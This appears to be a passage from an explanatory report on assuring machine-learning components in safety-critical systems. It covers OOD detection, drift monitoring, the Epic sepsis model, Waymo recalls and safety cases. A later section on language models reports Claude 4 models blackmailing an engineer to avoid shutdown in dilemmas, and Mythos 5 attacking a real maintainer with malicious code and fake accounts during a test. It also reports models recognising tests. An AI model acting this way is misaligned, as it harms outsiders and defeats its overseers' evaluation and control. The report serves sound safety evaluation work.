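Exchangeability is a slightly weaker assumption than independent draws from one distribution, but distribution shift still violates it. Suppose 949 of the images show day and 50 show night, and every night error is larger than every day error. The 950th smallest error is the smallest night error, so the band covers nearly all day images but only about 2% of night images. Coverage is 95% for the original mix and about 51% for a fleet with half its landings at night.

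In 2019 Tibshirani and colleagues published a weighted version of conformal prediction for covariate shift. It gives the calibration images the same weights as reweighted training, about 10 for night and 0.53 for day. The band must then cover 95% of the total weight, including the weight of the new image. This moves the limit to the 46th smallest of the 50 night errors. Coverage returns to 95% for the fleet as a whole but is only about 90% for night images.

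Setting the weights requires knowing the shift. The team can get the share of night landings from a timetable, but for most changes it would have to estimate the weights from unlabelled images. Weighting can't help with conditions missing from the calibration data, and those are the conditions where an OOD detector matters most.

Conformal methods can also set the detector's threshold using only familiar images. Under the same assumption, this guarantees a limit on false alarms, but not on how many unfamiliar images the detector misses.

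### What happens after an alarm

An alarm improves safety only if the system has something better to do:

| Response | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | The display removes the runway outline | A pilot who can land or break off the approach without it |
| Slow down and look again | A car approaches an unidentified object slowly | Time and space |
| Hand over | The system asks a human operator to take control | A warning early enough for the person to understand the situation |
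| Switch to a simpler system | A robot changes to a recovery routine | A fallback that works in the conditions that caused the alarm |

The National Academies give the example of a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car should slow down and move closer, perhaps with brighter headlights, and leave a wide margin if the object might move. An aircraft on approach cannot stop to look again, and at 70 metres per second, an alarm 1 km from the runway leaves the pilot about 14 seconds to respond.

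Abstaining lowers the error rate on the remaining images only if the detector picks out images where errors are more common than average. If the runway aid abstains on 5% of images and these contain 60% of its errors, the error rate on the rest falls from 1.45% to 0.61%. If it abstained on a random 5%, the rate would stay at 1.45%. An outline that flickers on and off could also distract the pilot, so the display might keep it hidden until several frames in a row have passed the check.

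In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) tested automatic switching on a real robot arm in a laboratory. The arm learned by trial and error to plug a USB connector into a circuit board. Before each movement, a second network estimated the risk of an unsafe event, such as excessive force, and how well its training data supported that estimate. If the risk or the uncertainty was too high, a recovery routine trained on human demonstrations took over.

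Without such protection, the arm caused an average of 56 unsafe events per three-hour session. Protection based on estimated risk alone reduced this to 32, and accounting for uncertainty as well reduced it to 15. The final success rate also rose, from 66% with risk alone to 83% with both. Each method had only three sessions, but the difference is large compared with the variation between sessions.

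The monitor caught 82% of unsafe runs in familiar conditions, but 57% when there were extra objects on the table and the cables were in different positions. Shithil and Liu state that their method does not guarantee that no unsafe events will occur. Fifteen such events in three hours are tolerable for a robot learning a task but not for an aircraft.

### Assuring the detector itself

If the safety argument relies on the detector, the detector needs its own requirements and evidence. Hodge and colleagues want measurable requirements, such as a maximum false alarm rate at a stated detection rate, instead of "a robust OOD detector". They care more about missed unfamiliar inputs than about a high AUC, but warn that too many false alarms slow the system down and make operators distrust it. The runway team would need to test the detector on about 60 independent images of runways with vehicles on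 them, with no misses, to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of such runways.

A detector's **running time** also matters, because a late alarm may be useless. Hodge and colleagues found that few papers report how long their detectors take, and fewer still give the worst-case time. In the USB experiment, Shithil and Liu's monitor took 2.6 milliseconds per decision, and an ensemble took 8.2.

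**Independence** from the main network is harder to achieve. A detector built into the network is efficient but shares the network's weaknesses. Suppose 1 frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar, the network is wrong on 30% of these frames, and the detector misses 10% of them. If the failures were independent, undetected errors would occur in 3 frames per 100,000. If the detector misses only frames that the network also gets wrong, the figure is 10 per 100,000. The team should measure how often both fail on the same frame rather than multiply the two rates.

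Some checks do not need a learned detector. The aircraft's position and an airport database can rule out a grass airstrip, and a weather report can show that visibility is below the limit. These checks cover the team's listed departures from the operational design domain, so the learned detector only has to handle the rest.

To test that detector, the National Academies suggest holding out some known kinds of novelty, and they recommend that a separate team collect the test data. The result is valid only if the known novelties are representative of future ones, which nobody can check before the system enters service. Once it is in service, the airline can store the images the detector flags and a random sample of those it accepts, and have people label both.

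## Monitoring a system in service

An OOD detector checks one image at a time, but some changes show up only across thousands of flights. A camera lens may cloud over slowly, or an airline may add new routes, without any single image looking strange. Engineers on the ground can look for these changes by comparing recent data from the fleet with older data, which is called drift detection.

### What to log

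For each approach, the aircraft could store a few images with the network's outlines, its confidence and the OOD detector's scores. Each record also needs the airport, time, weather, camera serial number and software version, so the team can tell whether errors began with a new route, a new camera or an update. Mismatched units can also mislead the team. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a program that assumes Celsius in a system that uses Fahrenheit, which would look like unusual weather in the data.

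They also want the system to log every violation of a safety requirement, because violations can invalidate the safety case. The runway aid would violate a requirement if it drew an outline on a taxiway. The team can find many of these violations after landing by using the aircraft's recorded position and an airport map to work out where the runway should have appeared in each image.

### Testing for drift

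The team can test for drift in the inputs (such as the brightness of the images), in the outputs (such as how often the network reports no runway) and in the error rate, which is the only one of the three that requires labels.

Suppose image brightness has a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 40, and the team compares 10,000 independent images from this month with 10,000 from a reference month. The standard error of the difference between the two means is 40 × √(2/10,000) = 0.57, and the team raises an alarm if the difference is more than three times that. Two changes then occur in different months:

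| | New camera software | New airport beside a river |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Every image is 3 levels brighter | 1% of images come from the new airport and are 10 levels darker |
| Change in mean brightness | 3 | −0.1 |
| Change divided by standard error | 5.3 | −0.2 |
| Alarm | Yes | No |
| Error rate before and after | 1.45% and 1.45% | 1.45% and 2.04% |

The first alarm correctly detects drift, but this drift doesn't affect safety because the network copes well with slightly brighter images. At the new airport, the network outlines the river in 60% of images, but images from there are too few to change the average brightness. A test of the network's confidence would also miss the problem if the network is as confident about the river as about a runway.

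Labels would help, though slowly. If annotators label 1,000 random images a month, they should find about 20 errors instead of the usual 14 or 15. Chance alone produces 20 or more about one month in ten. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart detects small, lasting increases sooner by carrying the excess forward:

S this month = max(0, S last month + errors this month − 17.25)

The constant is halfway between the usual 14.5 errors and the 20 that the team wants to detect. With an alarm at S = 15, the chart would take about six months on average to detect the rise. An alarm that requires 26 errors in one month would take about nine months and give more false alarms. Scoring each airport separately would detect the rise much faster, because the model would get about 6 of the 10 labelled images from the new airport wrong in the first month.

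But separate scores mean more tests, and therefore more false alarms. A team that checks 50 quantities a month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, should expect two or three a month.

### Late, selective and altered labels

Labels often arrive late. If annotators are six weeks behind and the fleet makes 10,000 landings a week, the fleet will make 60,000 landings before the team sees the first evidence of a new fault. In medicine, it can take years to learn whether a patient developed cancer.

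Labels can also come from an unrepresentative selection of images. Suppose the OOD detector flags 5% of images, the network is wrong on 15% of those and on 1% of the rest, and annotators label only the flagged images. The overall error rate is 1.7%. If the error rate on unflagged images doubles, the overall rate rises to 2.65%, but the annotators still see 15%. Labelling a random sample of unflagged images as well would reveal the change, and weighting the two error rates by each group's share of the images would give an estimate of the overall rate.

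In hospitals, the model can change the label itself. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, study models whose warnings prompt doctors to prevent the predicted illness. For example, suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and without treatment 50 of those 100 and 20 of the others would fall ill. Doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent 30 cases:

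| | Without treatment | As recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who fall ill | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Share of all ill patients whom the model flagged | 50 of 70 (71%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |

A model that warns doctors about patients at risk looks less accurate the more patients it helps to save, even though it is as good as before. A hospital could measure its true accuracy by hiding the warnings for randomly chosen patients, but this may harm those patients once doctors rely on the model.

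Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many cases the treatment prevented and add them back. Their method recovered the true accuracy in simulations. It depends on a good estimate of the treatment's effect, which requires the untestable assumption that the hospital has measured everything that influences both treatment and outcome. It also works only for models that make one prediction per patient.

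### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was a form of logistic regression, not a deep network, but monitoring it poses the same difficulties.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model updated its score every 15 minutes. Its AUC for whole stays was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. At the study's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis, and only about 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

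Part of the dispute was about labels. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis used a different definition of when sepsis begins, based on billing codes, and was not wrong. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in later evaluations elsewhere. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

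Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, based on decision trees and adjustable to each hospital's data. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The second version had a higher AUC in all four, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. Still, when each health system set its threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged visits involved sepsis.

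That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more patients or raise far more alarms. The 60% also excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model's scores are unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught only about 42% of all cases there.

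The labels in this study could also make the model look better than it is. A patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt them to do so. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that the recorded sepsis rate did not change after the new version arrived, which suggests this effect was small. But the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version, so the comparison cannot measure how much alerts from either version influence the labels.

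### Approving changes in advance

Manufacturers normally need permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they make a significant change to a medical device. Since 2022, US law has let them ask for this permission in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will retrain and test each new version, and what could go wrong. The manufacturer can then release updates within the plan without a new application. ECRI, a US healthcare safety non-profit, warns that a device's performance may still change unexpectedly under such a plan.

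A manufacturer also has to decide what should trigger a new evaluation. The sample documentation in *SMART*, a proposed template for clinical AI, calls for revalidation if the AUC falls below 0.72 or the share of ill patients shifts by more than 10%. Both triggers could miss a failure like the earlier one at Stanford, where the network still ranked patients well but most of its scores for two conditions fell below the threshold. The template's quarterly calibration check might detect such a failure.

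The FDA has not yet settled how manufacturers should measure performance in use. *Request For Public Comment* (FDA, 2025) asked hospitals and companies which measures, data sources and triggers they use, and stated that the agency was not proposing any policy. In August 2026, the agency sought views on monitoring devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency also plans to finalise, in the fiscal year that began in October, its 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life.

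On 3 December, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in practice. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for hospitals to help develop the method. ECRI's Marcus Schabacker advises hospitals to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools had a plan for monitoring after release. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found just three devices with studies of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

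### The crash record of driverless cars

Road crashes are easier to count than missed diagnoses. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers by using police records from the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. For the 271.3 million miles to June 2026, its published rates and differences imply these totals:

| Crashes | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% limits |
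|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any airbag deployed | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Any injury, front-to-rear crashes only | 88 | 169 | 48% | 36% to 58% |

The limits in the table come from the exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses for its crash rates, and are calculated as if the human figures were known exactly. They allow for chance but not for errors in the comparison. For example, Waymo raises the human injury figure because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%, which is outside the limits but still large.

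The record also covers only the conditions in which the cars drove. Waymo notes that its cities have no appreciable snowfall, and that it cannot yet adjust for the time of day. The percentage reductions may not carry over to a new city either. Waymo's injury crash rate varied from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles between cities, while the human rate varied from 1.95 to 6.71. The reduction was 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, mainly because the human rates differed.

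### Two recalls

In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 cars because the cars could hit chains, gates and similar barriers. Waymo reported 16 such collisions to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, none of which caused injuries. NHTSA had opened an investigation a year earlier and noted that some of the objects were clearly visible ones that a competent driver would have avoided. Waymo had installed new software before the recall.

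These documents show what the cars hit and which software they were running, but not why the collisions happened. Chains across a road may have been rare in the training data. The sensors may also have missed the chain, since a thin chain reflects little of their signal, or the planning software may have ignored an object that the network had detected. More training images would help in the first case but not necessarily in the others.

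The second recall, in December 2025, covered 3,067 cars that could pass stopped school buses. NHTSA had begun investigating in October, after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop sign out. Waymo said that the bus was partly blocking a driveway and that the car could not see the lights or the sign from its position. If so, the car may have been able to recognise school buses in ordinary views. The Austin school district continued to report violations after Waymo updated the software, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation. Neither recall established that gaps in the training data were the cause.

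### How an update can make things worse

Retraining a network changes parameters that it uses for every image, so fixing one kind of error can create another. Suppose the runway team adds images of rivers and retrains. On 10,000 test images, the new version corrects 60 of the old version's 145 errors but makes 35 new ones. The error rate falls from 1.45% to 1.2%, and a difference of 60 to 35 is unlikely to be due to chance. But suppose 100 of the test images show wet runways at night, and the old version was wrong on 30 of them. If 25 of the new errors are also among those 100 images, the error rate in those conditions could rise from 30% to 55%.

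The model's own decisions can also affect the new data. In the hospital example, half of the flagged patients would have fallen ill without treatment, but the records show that only 20% did. A model retrained on those records may learn that such patients are at low risk and stop flagging them. Doctors would then stop treating them early, and more would fall ill. The runway aid could develop a similar problem if annotators started from the network's outlines and corrected only obvious mistakes, because the next version would learn the errors they had missed.

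The National Academies call for a continuous cycle in which developers collect training and verification data for each new kind of object, retrain the network and adapt the software that uses its output. The runway team needs new verification images because it used the old ones to find the fault. It must also repeat the tests for each condition and for shortcuts, along with any formal proofs, because they all depend on the network's parameters. Retraining changes the network's features and confidence, so the team must set the OOD detector's threshold again. The check that the data cover the ODD remains valid if neither has changed.

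Before releasing the new version, the team can run it on airline flights while the pilot sees only the old version's outlines. Annotators can then find out which version makes fewer errors by labelling only the images on which the two disagree, perhaps 100 in 10,000. They should also label a random sample of the rest to check for mistakes that both versions make.

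## Judging general-purpose language models for safety-critical tasks

The runway team chose its own training images, so it could count them, search them for bias and retrain on better ones. A team that builds on a general-purpose language model usually can't do this, because the model's maker chose the training data and rarely discloses it.

Suppose the airline also wants an aid that tells crews whether a runway is closed. It plans to use a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) to read the airport's notices and check photographs for the painted cross that marks a closure. If the model misses a cross, a crew could land among construction workers, so this use is safety-critical too.

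Developers train general-purpose language models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and often images, from a vast collection taken largely from the web. In post-training, a much smaller set of examples and rewarded tasks teaches it to follow instructions and stay within limits. Each stage has its own training distribution. Outsiders don't know either distribution, so they can't tell whether, for example, a photograph of a closed runway is out of distribution. A situation can also be common in the pretraining data but absent from post-training, so that the model recognises it well but hasn't been trained how to act in it.

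### Test questions in the training data

Benchmark contamination occurs when the training data contain test questions or close copies of them. The airline can't prevent this kind of leakage by splitting its data, because someone else did the training. Suppose a model would answer 80% of new questions correctly but has memorised the answers to half of a public test. Its score is

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 80% = 90%,

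so the test shows only half the true error rate.

The most direct check for contamination is to write new questions and keep them private. With 100 old and 100 new questions, this model would score about 90% and 80%, but the standard error of the difference is 5 points, so chance could hide much of the contamination. The new questions also have to be as hard as the old ones, and Recht and colleagues had difficulty achieving this when they rebuilt the ImageNet test set. If the model runs on its maker's servers, the airline also has to send the questions to those servers the first time it uses them. One solution is to keep producing new questions. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) presents MedEvalArena, a medical benchmark that researchers can regenerate.

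Checking dates also helps, because a model can't have memorised a question written after its training ended. In *Teaching Claude Why*, a study of model conduct, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used models that Anthropic had pretrained before it published the test. The test must also be newer than the model's post-training, and a new test may still reuse old questions.

### Exam questions with the answer removed

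Testers can also rewrite a known question so that the memorised answer is no longer right. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this with MedQA, a standard set of multiple-choice medical questions. They took 100 questions and replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. All six models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and all six did worse on the altered questions:

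| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 points |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 85–93% | 49–62% | 26–37 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 points |

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasoned through the medicine would have kept its score, so they read the drop as a sign of pattern matching. But the altered questions are also harder. In the original version, the model only has to rate the right answer above the others, while in the altered version it has to reject all the other answers. A model that has memorised nothing and rejects each of three wrong answers 90% of the time, independently, would reject all three only 73% of the time (0.9³). Doctors might also score lower on the altered questions, but the study didn't test any.

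The results are also out of date, because the tests took place in March and April 2025. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models built for reasoning, lost the least accuracy, so later reasoning models may lose less still. Ordinary exam questions now leave little room to tell good models apart. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's national medical examination. A hospital would therefore have to test the model it means to use on the altered questions.

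### Seeing what is usually there

Vision-language models can also base an answer on what is normal for an object rather than on what the picture shows. This familiarity bias is a kind of shortcut, because the usual answer is nearly always right in the training data.

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on images of well-known things with one detail changed, such as a dog with five legs or an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. Every model scored 100% on the unaltered images, but average accuracy on the altered ones was 17.05%, and 75.70% of the answers described the familiar version instead. For animals with an extra leg, accuracy was 2.12%. GPT-5 and Grok-4, which came out later, did similarly badly.

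Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the models' image-processing parts, and it got the number of legs right 95.26% of the time. The output therefore contained the information, but the rest of the model didn't use it. The networks that Kirichenko and colleagues repaired by retraining only the last layer had a similar problem.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 554 pairs of images that differ in one count, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. The sixteen models, which included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In 77% of their errors on altered images, the models gave the usual number. Sonnet 5 had the highest score of any model on normal images, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered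 ones. The 49.5% average doesn't show an improvement on the 17.05% in the earlier study, because the images differ and guessing would score 25% on *CounterCount*'s four-option questions.

Telling the models that some images were altered raised their average to only 53.8%. Alzahrani and colleagues ran the main test with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Switching it on in four open models added 3.8 points on average, but they did not try this with the two closed models. The test also did not include the strongest models of late 2026. Familiarity bias clearly persists in models newer than those of early 2025, but these results don't show how much of it remains in a leading model that reasons at length and can zoom in on part of an image.

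An ordinary test could miss the bias in the airline's closure aid. If 1 photograph in 1,000 shows a closed runway, a model that always answers "open" is right 99.9% of the time. The airline needs pairs of photographs of the same runway with and without the cross. It should also test whether the aid detects when something is missing, such as a failed row of approach lights. In CounterCount, models gave the usual number for 64–67% of images with something removed, but only 22–36% of those with something added.

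### Ability and conduct

The closure aid must be able to spot a painted cross, but it must also behave as intended, for example by reporting that it could not open a notice instead of guessing its contents. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses "alignment" for whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. Either ability or intended behaviour can carry over to new conditions without the other. A model that remains able but stops behaving as intended can do more damage than one that stops working.

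Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Researchers first demonstrated it in small game-playing agents trained by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to a reward more likely. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) describes a simulated mouse trained to find cheese in randomly generated mazes, always with the cheese in the top right corner. When the researchers put the cheese somewhere else, the mouse could still find its way through new mazes, but it went to the corner instead of the cheese. Going to the corner and going to the cheese had earned the same reward throughout training, so nothing in training favoured the intended goal.

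In another maze, the agent's target was a yellow line. When the agent was then offered a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem. This is a mistake only if the designers cared about shape and not colour. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced this result in a simpler maze.

More varied training reduces the problem. In the video game CoinRun, agents trained on levels with a coin at the right-hand end usually ran past a coin placed in the middle. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents learned to collect coins anywhere in a level once the training coins were scattered over the rightmost 20%. As with augmentation, the developers had to know which feature to vary. This is easy to identify in CoinRun but much harder for a language model, because its developers can't list all the rules that would have fitted its training examples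 equally well.

### Teaching reasons instead of cases

Kutasov and colleagues studied a fault Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. In fictional dilemmas, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers attribute this mostly to a gap in post-training, where nearly all the examples of good conduct were ordinary chats. In the dilemmas, the model worked on its own with software tools.

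They trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests. Developers count training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words:

| Further training | Amount of text | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusing to misbehave in dilemmas like those in the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the model explaining its ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
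| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advising people on dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice examples, a person faces the dilemma and the model only comments on it, so these examples look least like the tests. They still worked as well as a set of test-like cases with 28 times as much text. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader audit, while training on test-like dilemmas brought no improvement outside the tests. Anthropic saw the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on test-like dilemmas. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

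Explaining the reasons probably helped, but the quality of the answers also mattered. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. These results come from invented dilemmas and older models, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a current model would behave in an airline.

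The airline can still use the result when it reads a model maker's safety report. A near-zero failure rate on a behaviour test is weak evidence if the maker also trained the model on similar cases. This is a form of contamination, even if no test questions leaked.

Other repairs have carried over better. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods for ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark kept out of the search, in longer audit conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But these tests covered faults that the training had targeted, so they required less generalisation than a move from chatting to working alone with tools. Lindsey (2026), writing from inside Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic.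 He says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgement is based on experience rather than a single experiment, but it agrees with what Kutasov and colleagues found when they trained directly on test-like cases.

### When a model recognises the test

In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 an exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its safeguards against hacking were turned off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer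 into accepting it. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this case with simulated internet responses. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. As the evidence grew, the model more often said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued attacking in every run, even with all 16 pieces. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, showed a similar gap between answers and actions. A model's answers about the rules are therefore poor evidence of how it will act, so the airline has to watch what the model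 does during a long task.

The researchers suspect that the model's alignment training carries over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They could not confirm this because they lacked details of Anthropic's training.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 0.3% and 0%. The later models also recognised far more often that someone was testing their alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of its runs. The researchers therefore can't say how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

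A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tasks it takes to be real and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 95% of tests, its measured rate is

0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0% = 0.5%,

but in real use it is 10%. The test itself has created a distribution shift, and a larger test of the same kind would only measure the 0.5% more precisely. Evaluators could count only the runs in which the model's written reasoning doesn't mention a test. This is an incomplete remedy, because models can leave things out of that reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

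Tests can also make a model look worse than it would be in real use. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% of those runs its reasoning described the responses from its tools as fabricated, so it might behave better when it believes the consequences are real. This is weak reassurance, because Mythos 5 had also described its targets as simulated when they were real people. AISI's researchers advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation.

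### Which earlier steps still apply

| Step for the runway network | For the closure aid |
|---|---|
| Write the ODD | Still applies. The airline lists the permitted airports, photographs and requests, and ordinary software rejects anything else |
| Check the training data for coverage and bias | Impossible without the data. The airline checks that its test data cover the ODD |
| Estimate the error on a held-out test set | Still applies, with unpublished photographs taken after the model's training ended |
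| Look for shortcuts | Edited pairs of images still work. Methods that use the network's internal features need a model with published parameters |
| Calculate bounds or formal proofs | Of little use, since bounds for language models limit the average loss in predicting text, and verifiers can't handle models this large |
| Detect unfamiliar inputs | Compare each photograph with the airline's own test images, because the training images are unknown |
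| Monitor in service | Still applies, and the records must include every action the model takes |

Updates need more care with a general-purpose model because its maker may replace a version on its own schedule, whereas the runway team decides when to retrain its own network. The airline should specify the model version in its contract and repeat its tests before accepting another.

The runway network needed no test of conduct because it can only draw an outline. The airline can run long trials of the closure aid with the same tools and permissions as in service, but some models are good at recognising tests, so it shouldn't rely on a clean result to show that the aid is safe. Järviniemi and colleagues regard alignment as only one safeguard, and want test environments built so that a model could not cause harm even if it tried. The airline can apply the same principle by letting the aid read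 notices and photographs but not send messages or change a flight plan, so that the worst it can do is give a wrong answer. Some wrong answers could still be failures of conduct, such as reporting that a notice shows no closure when the model never opened it. Ordinary software can catch this failure by logging which files the model opened and withholding the answer if any are missing from the log.

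## Building the safety case and meeting the rules

The runway team now has coverage tables, audit findings, test results and a monitoring plan. A reviewer also needs to know which claim each document supports, and how much of the safety argument would still hold if one document turned out to be wrong. The safety case, the structured argument that the aid is safe for its stated use, sets this out.

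### From evidence to argument

Suppose the airline's safety assessment tolerates one approach in 10 million on which the pilot follows a dangerous outline, meaning one drawn around anything other than an open runway. Ordinary software compares each outline with the aircraft's position and removes 99% of the dangerous ones. Pilots notice 99% of the rest. The network may then draw a dangerous outline on 1 approach in 1,000, because

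0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10 million.

The team bases its main **claim** on this number: the network draws a dangerous outline on fewer than 1 in 1,000 approaches. The claim holds only in a stated **context**, which includes the ODD, the camera and the software version. The team breaks the claim into **sub-claims**, such as that the data cover the ODD, and attaches **evidence** to each. It also writes down its **doubts**. Safety engineers often draw all this as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

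### The six stages of AMLAS

In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), at the University of York, divide the work into six stages that run alongside development. Each ends with an argument pattern, a template that the team fills in with its own evidence. A short version for the runway network might look like this:

| Stage | Claim | Evidence | Stated doubt |
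|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The team knows what the aircraft's safety requires of the network | Safety assessment of the whole system | The pilots' 99% comes from daytime simulator trials |
| 2. Requirements | Fewer than 1 dangerous outline in 1,000 approaches, and edges within 5 pixels | Review by pilots, simulation | At 6 km a narrow runway is only 14 pixels wide |
| 3. Data | The data cover the ODD and the labels are right | Coverage tables, rechecked labels | Few wet runways at night |
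| 4. Learning | The team chose and trained the network sensibly | Development log, internal tests | Some shortcuts may remain |
| 5. Verification | The finished network meets the requirements on data its developers never saw | 3,000 recorded approaches, no dangerous outlines | About 60 of them on wet runways at night |
| 6. Deployment | It still meets them in the aircraft | Tests of the installed system, monitoring plan | The network and the OOD detector may fail on the same frame |

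The first stage deliberately leaves out how the component works. For example, "Outline the correct runway" would be the requirement whatever technology was used. The safety case for the network rests on the assumption that this requirement is right, and that assumption has to be justified in the safety case for the whole aircraft.

In the second stage, the team turns the requirement into something measurable. Hawkins and colleagues always ask for both performance and robustness, and want the measures to reflect harm, not only count errors.

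The data stage requires relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Since few real datasets cover every combination of conditions, developers have to list the gaps and explain why each is tolerable. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which the same model made 30% fewer errors after three specialists settled their disagreements by discussion instead of majority vote.

AMLAS calls for a set of verification data separate from the data used for development and internal testing. People outside the development team gather it to try to make the network fail. They keep it from the developers, who could otherwise fix the particular failures it exposes without fixing the underlying weakness.

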